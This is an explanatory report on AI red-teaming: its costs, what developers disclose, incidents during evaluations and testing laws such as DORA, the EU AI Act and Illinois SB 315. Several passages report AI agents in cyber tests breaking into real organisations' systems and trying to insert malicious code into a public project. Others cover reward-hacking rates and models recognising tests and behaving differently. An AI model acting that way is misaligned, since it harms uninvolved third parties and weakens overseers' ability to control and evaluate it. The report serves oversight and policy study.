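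Sharing test material costs less than sharing people. Ofcom mentions AI Verify, a Singapore government programme that provides a catalogue of tests for language models. The hospital groups could similarly exchange descriptions of dangerous answers without revealing anything about their patients.

### Damage done by the test itself

A red-team exercise can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

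An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, in which the models had to break into invented companies' systems. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The organisations then had to help repair the damage from a test they had not commissioned.

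Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns.

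Anthropic later resumed the external evaluations with new requirements. By default, evaluators must run each test in an isolated environment without internet access and check the isolation beforehand. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor the test so they can stop it if the model exceeds those limits. Anthropic requires solvable tasks because a model that can't complete a task as intended may look for a way to do it outside the permitted area.

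Investigating the incidents took much longer than stopping the tests. Anthropic later discovered that its first review had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for at least eight weeks. Anthropic has not given a cost for any of this work.

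The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident that month. It had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but it had to stop related tests, notify the people affected and help remove what the agents had left online.

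AISI's incident shows an advantage and a weakness of permanent testers. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A small team assembled for one month might have had nobody watching the network. But AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

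The hospital's exercise is much less dangerous, but it could still hurt somebody. If the test copy connected to the real calendar by mistake, it could cancel patients' appointments. An invented message about chest pain could occupy the only nurse on duty on a Sunday night while a real patient waited.

Preventing such accidents adds to the cost of both arrangements. Suppose it costs $40,000 to build and check a safe test system. If every temporary team had to pay this but the permanent team paid it only once a year, p would rise to $160,000 and F to $640,000. The permanent team would then be cheaper from the fifth test of the year instead of the seventh.

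## What do red-team reports disclose?

Patients who use the hospital's chatbot will read very little of what its testers found. Suppose the pharmacist on the red team poses as a 58-year-old woman whose chest has felt tight since lunch and who blames a curry. In three of ten tries, the chatbot suggests an antacid and an appointment the next morning. The rule that should pass such messages to a nurse is triggered only by the word "pain", so no nurse sees them. The pharmacist saves all ten conversations and notes that the chatbot seems most reassuring when patients suggest a harmless cause themselves.

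In his private report to the medical director, the team leader groups this case with others under "excessive reassurance" and rates it as serious. He leaves out the seven good answers, so the director can't tell how often the flaw appears. He also leaves out the pharmacist's suspicion about harmless causes, because she had no time to test it.

The hospital rents its model and can't retrain it, so the director asks an engineer to add the word "tight" to the rule that sends messages to a nurse. Sending every message about the chest to a nurse would be safer, but one nurse could not answer them all on a Sunday night. Nobody writes this reason down, so whoever reviews the rule next year won't know that the director chose the narrower fix because of staffing.

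The engineer sends the pharmacist's message 20 more times, and it reaches a nurse each time. This is good evidence that the repair works for that message. But the pharmacist has gone back to her job, and nobody tries other wordings, such as "heavy" or "squeezing". On launch day the hospital publishes a system card with the sentence "Experts found no serious flaw in this version", which is true because the experts never tested it.

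Better notes would prevent some of these losses. In a 2024 pilot, NIST (2025) had red-teamers fill in a form on how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took. The form also asked whether it was obvious when an attack had worked, and whether they had come across harmful results outside their assigned scenario.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

The 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues is the best baseline for what organisations disclosed. They examined six exercises, two on versions of Anthropic's Claude and one each on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and the models at DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks.

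Vague aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with risks that Feffer and colleagues consider undisputed, such as leaking private information, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. A success rate for hate speech is hard to interpret unless the testers publish their definition.

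Organisers usually disclosed the pay or working time of crowdsourced testers, who spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, but said less about experts. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. None of the six organisers published the full cost.

The public saw specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks that its online workers wrote, and the organisers of the other two exercises released a selection.

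Every exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers may have fixed the problems first, but they often gave too little detail to show whether the fixes had worked. The researchers warn that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval, with developers announcing that they have tested a model without disclosing what they found or fixed.

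The study covers only what organisations published, which may be much less than what they did. Feffer and colleagues found the exercises through news stories and public reports, and a company could have retested its model thoroughly without reporting it. Six cases are also too few to represent the industry.

Feffer and colleagues want every report to state, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the system has had. Their longer list of questions for organisers includes who is in charge of each repair and what justifies withholding or delaying any details.

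### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published since

Some later disclosures do much better on these points. Anthropic's 2025 paper on its classifiers gave the number of active participants, a range for the hours they worked and the rule for a successful jailbreak. It also described the reports that came close to meeting that rule. This gave readers enough information to disagree with Anthropic's choices, as Simon Willison did when he objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks.

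OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as Penligent described it, reported the universal cyber jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found before the release. Readers could also learn how OpenAI responded and what doubts the testers had about that response. In 2024, by contrast, Feffer and colleagues often couldn't find out what had happened after a finding.

OpenAI also published refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in cyber jailbreak tests. The comparison is useful, but to judge the requests that Astra did not refuse, readers also need to know how many requests OpenAI tried, how many times it repeated each one and how dangerous the successful ones were.

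Developers now sometimes name the outsiders who tested a model. Gray Swan appears in 11 system cards, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Naming Gray Swan only partly identifies the testers, since about 15,000 people use its platform.

These examples suggest that disclosure of results has improved more than disclosure of costs. Prize amounts are easy to find, but figures for staff time and repairs are not. The examples come from only two developers, which largely decided for themselves what to disclose.

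### What a reader needs to know

CSET points out that people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe. The hospital's sentence invites the same mistake. To interpret "Experts found no serious flaw in this version", a reader would need 12 further pieces of information, shown here with invented answers:

| Item | What the hospital would have to add |
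|---|---|
| Question | Can the chatbot talk a patient out of seeking urgent care? Nobody tested its advice on medicines. |
| Dates | 2 to 27 March, for a launch on 1 June |
| Hours | 640 |
| Team | An emergency doctor, a pharmacist, an interpreter and a security tester, all chosen by the medical director |
| Model version | The version of 1 March, which the developer has since updated twice |
| Safeguards active | Nurse rule on in 900 conversations and off in 300 |
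| Number of attempts | 1,200 conversations, of which 14 succeeded |
| Rule for success | The chatbot advises waiting, and no nurse sees the message, when an emergency doctor would call an ambulance |
| Severity | Five of the 14 serious, because they occurred with the nurse rule on |
| Fixes | Three words added to the nurse rule, and no change to the model |
| Retest | An engineer repeated the five serious conversations 20 times each, without new wording |
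| Withheld | Two prompts that also work on other hospitals' chatbots |

The overall success rate of about 1.2% combines tests with the nurse rule on and off, so it does not describe any system a patient would use. Testers succeeded in nine of 300 conversations (3%) with the rule off and five of 900 (about 0.6%) with it on. The hospital could have lowered the overall rate just by running more conversations with the rule on.

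A reported failure rate also depends on how the results are counted. In NIST's pilot, reviewers read conversations with AI applications and judged whether each application had broken its rules. Some conversations received more than one judgement. Of 964 judgements, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine". In the other 223, the reviewer's answer to an earlier question had already ruled out a decision. The failure rate is 19% of all judgements, but 29% of those that were "yes" or "no". Both figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only one could easily misunderstand it. NIST also counted an application as breaking its rules if it withheld permitted information, so some of the failures may have been excessive caution.

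A strict rule for what counts as a flaw can exclude rare but serious failures. CSET explains that participants at DEF CON's 2024 event had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. This keeps a single unusual answer from counting as a flaw, but a hospital would want to know about an answer that could kill someone even if it appeared only once in 200 conversations.

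### What would help an attacker?

The hospital has a good reason to withhold the two prompts in the last row. Attacks often work on more than one model, as the contest on hidden prompt injections showed. A developer that publishes a working attack may therefore endanger its competitors' users before those competitors can fix the weakness.

CSET also finds it understandable that companies protect proprietary data and don't reveal exactly how they search for weaknesses. An attacker who knows what a company tests can look elsewhere. Feffer and colleagues add that a complete record of the attacks could overwhelm the people it was meant to inform. The hospital's transcripts might also contain real patients' details.

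These are good reasons to keep prompts, transcripts and some details of safeguards secret, but much weaker reasons to hide how many hours the testers worked or what qualifications they had. Feffer and colleagues think that publishing what an exercise cost carries relatively little risk and would help outsiders plan their own.

Feffer and colleagues want reports to identify important risks that a team knowingly left untested, but such a list could also show attackers where to start. The hospital might tell the public that it didn't test the chatbot's advice on medicines, but not say which drug combinations worried the pharmacist. A patient could then ask a pharmacist instead of the chatbot.

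### Disclosing less, or disclosing later

A developer can publish a summary that states what it has left out and why. NIST's example results from the pilot label three applications only as A, B and C, so readers can study the scoring method without learning whose product received which score. This anonymity protects the companies that volunteered, but it means the results don't help anyone choose between their products. Readers of a summary have to trust whoever decided what to omit, unless an independent evaluator has seen the full version.

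Another remedy is to tell the developer about a flaw immediately and the public later. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. The researchers notified OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after publication, and it also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. Other researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic privately about jailbreaks, but most of the flaws remained. Publication may put more pressure on a developer than a private warning, though this is only one case.

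Delaying publication of an attack works best when the developer can update every copy of the model. It is less useful for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Some users will keep an old version for years, so publishing the attack may still put them at risk.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outside researchers would report flaws in a standard format, and developers would run disclosure programmes that protected researchers who followed agreed rules from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass reports on to other organisations that a flaw might affect, since a developer that receives a private report may repair its own model and never warn anyone else. The proposals mainly concern flaws found by outsiders and would not require companies to publish their own red teams' work.

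The hospital could combine these remedies by publishing the 12 facts on launch day and immediately sending the two prompts to the model's developer and the other hospitals. It could then publish the prompts once everyone had repaired their systems, or after a deadline if repairs took too long.

### A US exercise without a public report

A sponsor can also keep an entire report from the public. In October 2024, red-teamers met at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, to attack products from four companies. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that Humane Intelligence organised the exercise with an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". The organisers selected the testers from the 30 highest scorers in NIST's online pilot, which had enrolled 457 people that autumn. The testers tried to make the products misbehave in six categories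 of risk and judged whether NIST's framework for generative AI was a useful guide.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays a *WIRED* investigation, describes the exercise as part of a NIST programme. It reports that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards in two days. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The number of testers is hard to reconcile with a team chosen from 30 people, and an official report could have settled this basic point.

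There is good evidence that the report was never published. One of the testers confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and notes the timing, January 2025, when President Trump took office. The reason is less certain. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* the findings were withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming administration, but a former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

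Some of the results could have been published without helping attackers. Testers reportedly found several categories in NIST's framework too vague to use. Other organisations using the framework could have learned from this criticism without seeing any of the 139 attacks. A later paper by Kennedy and colleagues describes the design of the exercise but does not list the flaws.

NIST did publish a report on the online pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, which covers seven applications from five organisations. Testers tried to obtain television spoilers, unsuitable recipes and false travel directions, as stand-ins for more serious failures such as leaking private information. Publishing those results was unlikely to threaten security or cause political embarrassment. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, has also published lessons from a later competition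 with Gray Swan in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. NIST's disclosure practice therefore varies from one exercise to another.

### Gray Swan's public ranking

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Because 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of a scenario, the figure must reflect repeated runs or partial scores, and readers need to know which to interpret it.

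The tracker is Gray Swan's own product. Forbes reports that the company sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Gray Swan also sells software that blocks attacks on AI models, so alarming results could bring in customers. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

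The published results do not show obvious favouritism. OpenAI's model came first for reward hacking, but Google's models did best against prompt injection, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a reward-hacking rate of 50.9%. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tests, yet one of its models did worst against prompt injection. Gray Swan's business interests could still influence which tests it includes or how it describes them, and this would be harder to detect from the scores.

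The tracker's results can also lose detail when others repeat them. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives 2.3% as the attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, a 2.3% chance of at least one success in 15 would mean that each attack had about a 0.16% chance of succeeding. A reader who took 2.3% as the chance for each attack would expect about a 29% chance of at least one success in 15. For the weakest model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the reported 94.3% within 15 attacks would correspond to about 17% for each attack.

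### Do permanent teams publish less?

No study seems to have measured whether permanent red teams publish less than temporary ones, but there are reasons to expect that they do. A temporary exercise ends with a report, while a permanent team can pass its findings to the engineers and start on the next product. Permanent teams also test many products before release, when companies have the most to keep confidential.

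Microsoft's permanent team has tested more than 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues published eight general lessons from that work, with examples. Other red-teamers can learn from these, but customers will often not find the results for a particular product there. By contrast, the organisers of the temporary DEF CON event in 2023 published a report on that event. They let their government, corporate and civil-society partners review it in advance, according to OODA Loop, but say they did the analysis independently.

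Temporary exercises can also restrict disclosure. The report on the Arlington exercise was never published, and OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 required participants to keep every prompt and finding confidential. The sponsor's interests may affect disclosure more than how long the team lasts.

A fair study would list exercises of both kinds before anyone knew whether their sponsors would publish, then count how many of the 12 facts became public within a year. Researchers would need the sponsors' cooperation to make this list, because outsiders rarely hear about an unpublished exercise unless a participant talks.

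## How often do rules require outside testing?

Testing laws tend to produce temporary exercises, because an official can check a dated report more easily than continuing work. If the law required the hospital group to test its chatbot continuously, the regulator would have to visit often and judge whether the testers were doing enough. With a report due by 30 June each year, the regulator could ask for it on 1 July, and a missing report would be a clear breach. Even a hospital with a permanent red team would then have to turn part of that team's work into an exercise with a start, an end and a report.

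A European Union law requires outside testing in finance and specifies who may do it. The newer AI laws are much less specific about outside testing, and some cover only audits.

### Attacks on banks every three years

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers how banks, insurers and other financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks. Regulators identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage, and these firms must undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The ECB directly supervises the euro area's most important banks and can change how often they must test.

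Despite its name, this test is red teaming. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, the test imitates a complete attack on a firm's people, procedures and technology.

A firm may use its own employees as testers but must hire external ones for every third test, according to *DORA*, a set of answers from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, about the EU law of that name. The law's preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, says that firms should be able to use their existing resources if the supervisor approves and nobody has a conflict of interest. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must always use external testers.

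A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding a consultant to its own team. A firm that tests every three years and uses its own staff whenever the rule allows would face an entirely external team only once in nine years. But an outside company must always research the likely attackers, even when employees carry out the test.

Internal testers must have worked for the firm, or for a technology company in the same group, for the previous 12 months. External teams normally need a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each. A bank chooses and pays its external testers, much as AI developers choose their evaluators, but the authority overseeing the test can veto the choice.

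### One test from notice to repair plan

A test begins when the authority notifies the firm that it has to hold one.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The firm submits a project plan and a code name | Within three months of the notice |
| The firm proposes which of its functions to attack | Within six months of the notice |
| An outside company studies likely attackers and targets | Usually about four weeks |
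| The testers attack the firm's live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| The testers submit their report | Within four weeks of the end of the attack |
| The defenders report, and both sides replay the attack | Within ten weeks of the end of the attack |
| The firm submits a summary and a repair plan | Within eight weeks of the authority's acceptance of both reports |

A firm that used all the time allowed and ran an attack of the minimum length would take about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority needed for its own approvals.

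Only a small control team and the firm's top managers know about the test, because the staff who defend the firm's networks would be more alert than usual if they expected an attack. The FAA's red team saw the same effect when airports received notice of its visits. If the defenders find out, the ECB can refuse to certify the test.

The company that studies the attackers proposes several scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. No more than one may be based on a speculative future threat. This limit keeps the exercise realistic for a bank, because testers have many known attackers to imitate. It would be more of a problem for AI, because some of the most serious risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, have few precedents.

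Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up". For example, the control team might give them access to an internal network they failed to break into, so they can find out how much damage an intruder could do there. The hospital's testers would do something similar by switching off the rule that sends urgent messages to a nurse.

After the attack, the testers and the defenders review it together step by step. The firm then has to produce a plan that gives the cause of each weakness, how and when the firm will fix it, who is responsible and what could happen if the firm does nothing. Many AI exercises have no equivalent of this plan.

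At the end, the firm receives a certificate that it conducted the test properly, not that it withstood the attack. According to the ECB, the test is meant to show a bank its strengths and weaknesses, not simply whether it meets the requirements.

The attack itself may take only 12 weeks out of three years, but the FMA says that firms must also test critical systems at least once a year and after major changes or incidents. Financial firms therefore combine frequent ordinary testing, which a permanent team can do, with an occasional full-scale attack.

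### What triggers a test of an AI model

AI rules differ from these in what triggers a test and in what outsiders have to do.

| Rule | Trigger | Outsiders' task | Required frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A highly capable general-purpose model | None required, since the developer may do the testing | No fixed interval |
| EU code of practice | Mainly the release of such a model | Evaluate the model, with exceptions | No fixed interval |
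| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar | Audit the developer's compliance with safety procedures | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The developer's own decision | Assess an AI system's risks | None |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, which their own employees can do. Developers who sign the code of practice, which helps them show that they comply, also agree to have independent external evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. Of these rules, the code comes closest to requiring an outside red team, but signing is voluntary, and the exception for not finding anyone qualified could be broad in a field with few experienced evaluators.

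Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement for independent verification as the main difference from earlier laws, which generally rely on developers' own reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require audits until a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

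The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly independent audit of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

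### An audit can pass a dangerous model

The Illinois auditor examines procedures and does not have to attack a model. Developers must describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and state in each model's report how much outsiders were involved. A developer that used very few outsiders could apparently say so and still pass.

Suppose the hospital had promised to hold an exercise before launch, record the findings and assign someone to fix each one. An auditor could find all the documents in order, but the chatbot might still fail to pass on patients who wrote that their chest was "squeezing", because nobody had tested that word. A red team might find this flaw in an afternoon but might not notice if the hospital had skipped its promised review of the previous year's repairs.

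The Illinois auditor has some advantages over many red teams. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

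Another provision of the law is closer to continuous oversight. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. However, developers write these summaries themselves and can propose another reasonable schedule.

California has so far focused on who is qualified to do outside testing. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one, but they may want to, because an audit done under the state's standards can count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if someone sues over harm that their AI caused.

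A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. The risk of removal could discourage leniency, since an auditor removed for favouring one developer might lose its other clients too. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, expects the two measures to prepare the way for compulsory audits.

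### Do fixed cycles encourage testing to pass?

Critics of fixed cycles can argue that they encourage developers to prepare for the audit rather than reduce the danger. A developer that expected its auditor every March could update its records in February. It could also promise very little in its framework, because the auditor will hold it to those promises. Illinois makes it harder to weaken a framework later by requiring developers to publish and justify any important change within 30 days, but a developer that promised little from the start would not need to make such a change.

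Financial firms have less chance to prepare because their defenders don't know about the test, and less reason to because the certificate doesn't depend on repelling the attack. But the control team knows months in advance, and could postpone a risky software change or propose attacks on the functions that the firm defends best. The authority has to approve the choice of functions, which limits the firm's ability to pick well-defended ones but not its ability to postpone software changes. The European Commission based its rules on experience with an earlier testing framework, but the regulation contains no figures for how much firms' defences improved.

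Three years would also be far too long an interval for AI. If a developer released a new version every two months, even an annual exercise would cover only one version in six. A law could instead require a test before each major release, but developers would then have a reason to describe major changes as minor.

Without a legal minimum, outside testing depends on the developer's goodwill. In 2023 seven leading AI companies, including OpenAI, agreed to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which committed them to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Less than two years later, the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's models had only days. Testing that short could still meet the commitment, but a bank that gave its red team only a few days would break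 the 12-week rule.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. OpenAI links its resident evaluators to its commitments under the accord, but the evaluators still had to negotiate with the company over what they could see.

Governments can also shorten the time for review when the industry objects. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the US government can review powerful AI models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but that Trump delayed signing after the industry objected. The final order allows 30 days, which is about 21 working days, just over the 20 in the EU code.

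Another objection is that compulsory audits are premature. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce said that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The history of the financial rules gives her some support, because the ECB published its testing framework in 2018, almost seven years before DORA made such tests compulsory, and regulators and testers had time to learn what worked. But the lack of standards is a reason to develop them quickly, as SB 813 is meant to do, rather than rely on goodwill indefinitely.

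The case for a legal minimum is stronger than the case against it, because a minimum does not stop anyone from testing more often. The risk of testing to pass depends more on what the test rewards and who knows about it than on whether the law sets a minimum. The Illinois audit is more vulnerable to this risk than the European bank test, because the developer knows it is coming and has an interest in a favourable published report.

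AI regulators could copy the secrecy of the bank tests, though it would be more useful for testing a developer's staff than its models. A model can't prepare for an audit in advance, but it may recognise a test and behave differently. The staff who watch for misuse are more like a bank's defenders, who could prepare if they knew a test was coming. An outside team could pose as ordinary customers for 12 weeks and try to get help with a cyberattack, to see whether anyone at the developer noticed. Only a few senior managers and the regulator would know about the test.
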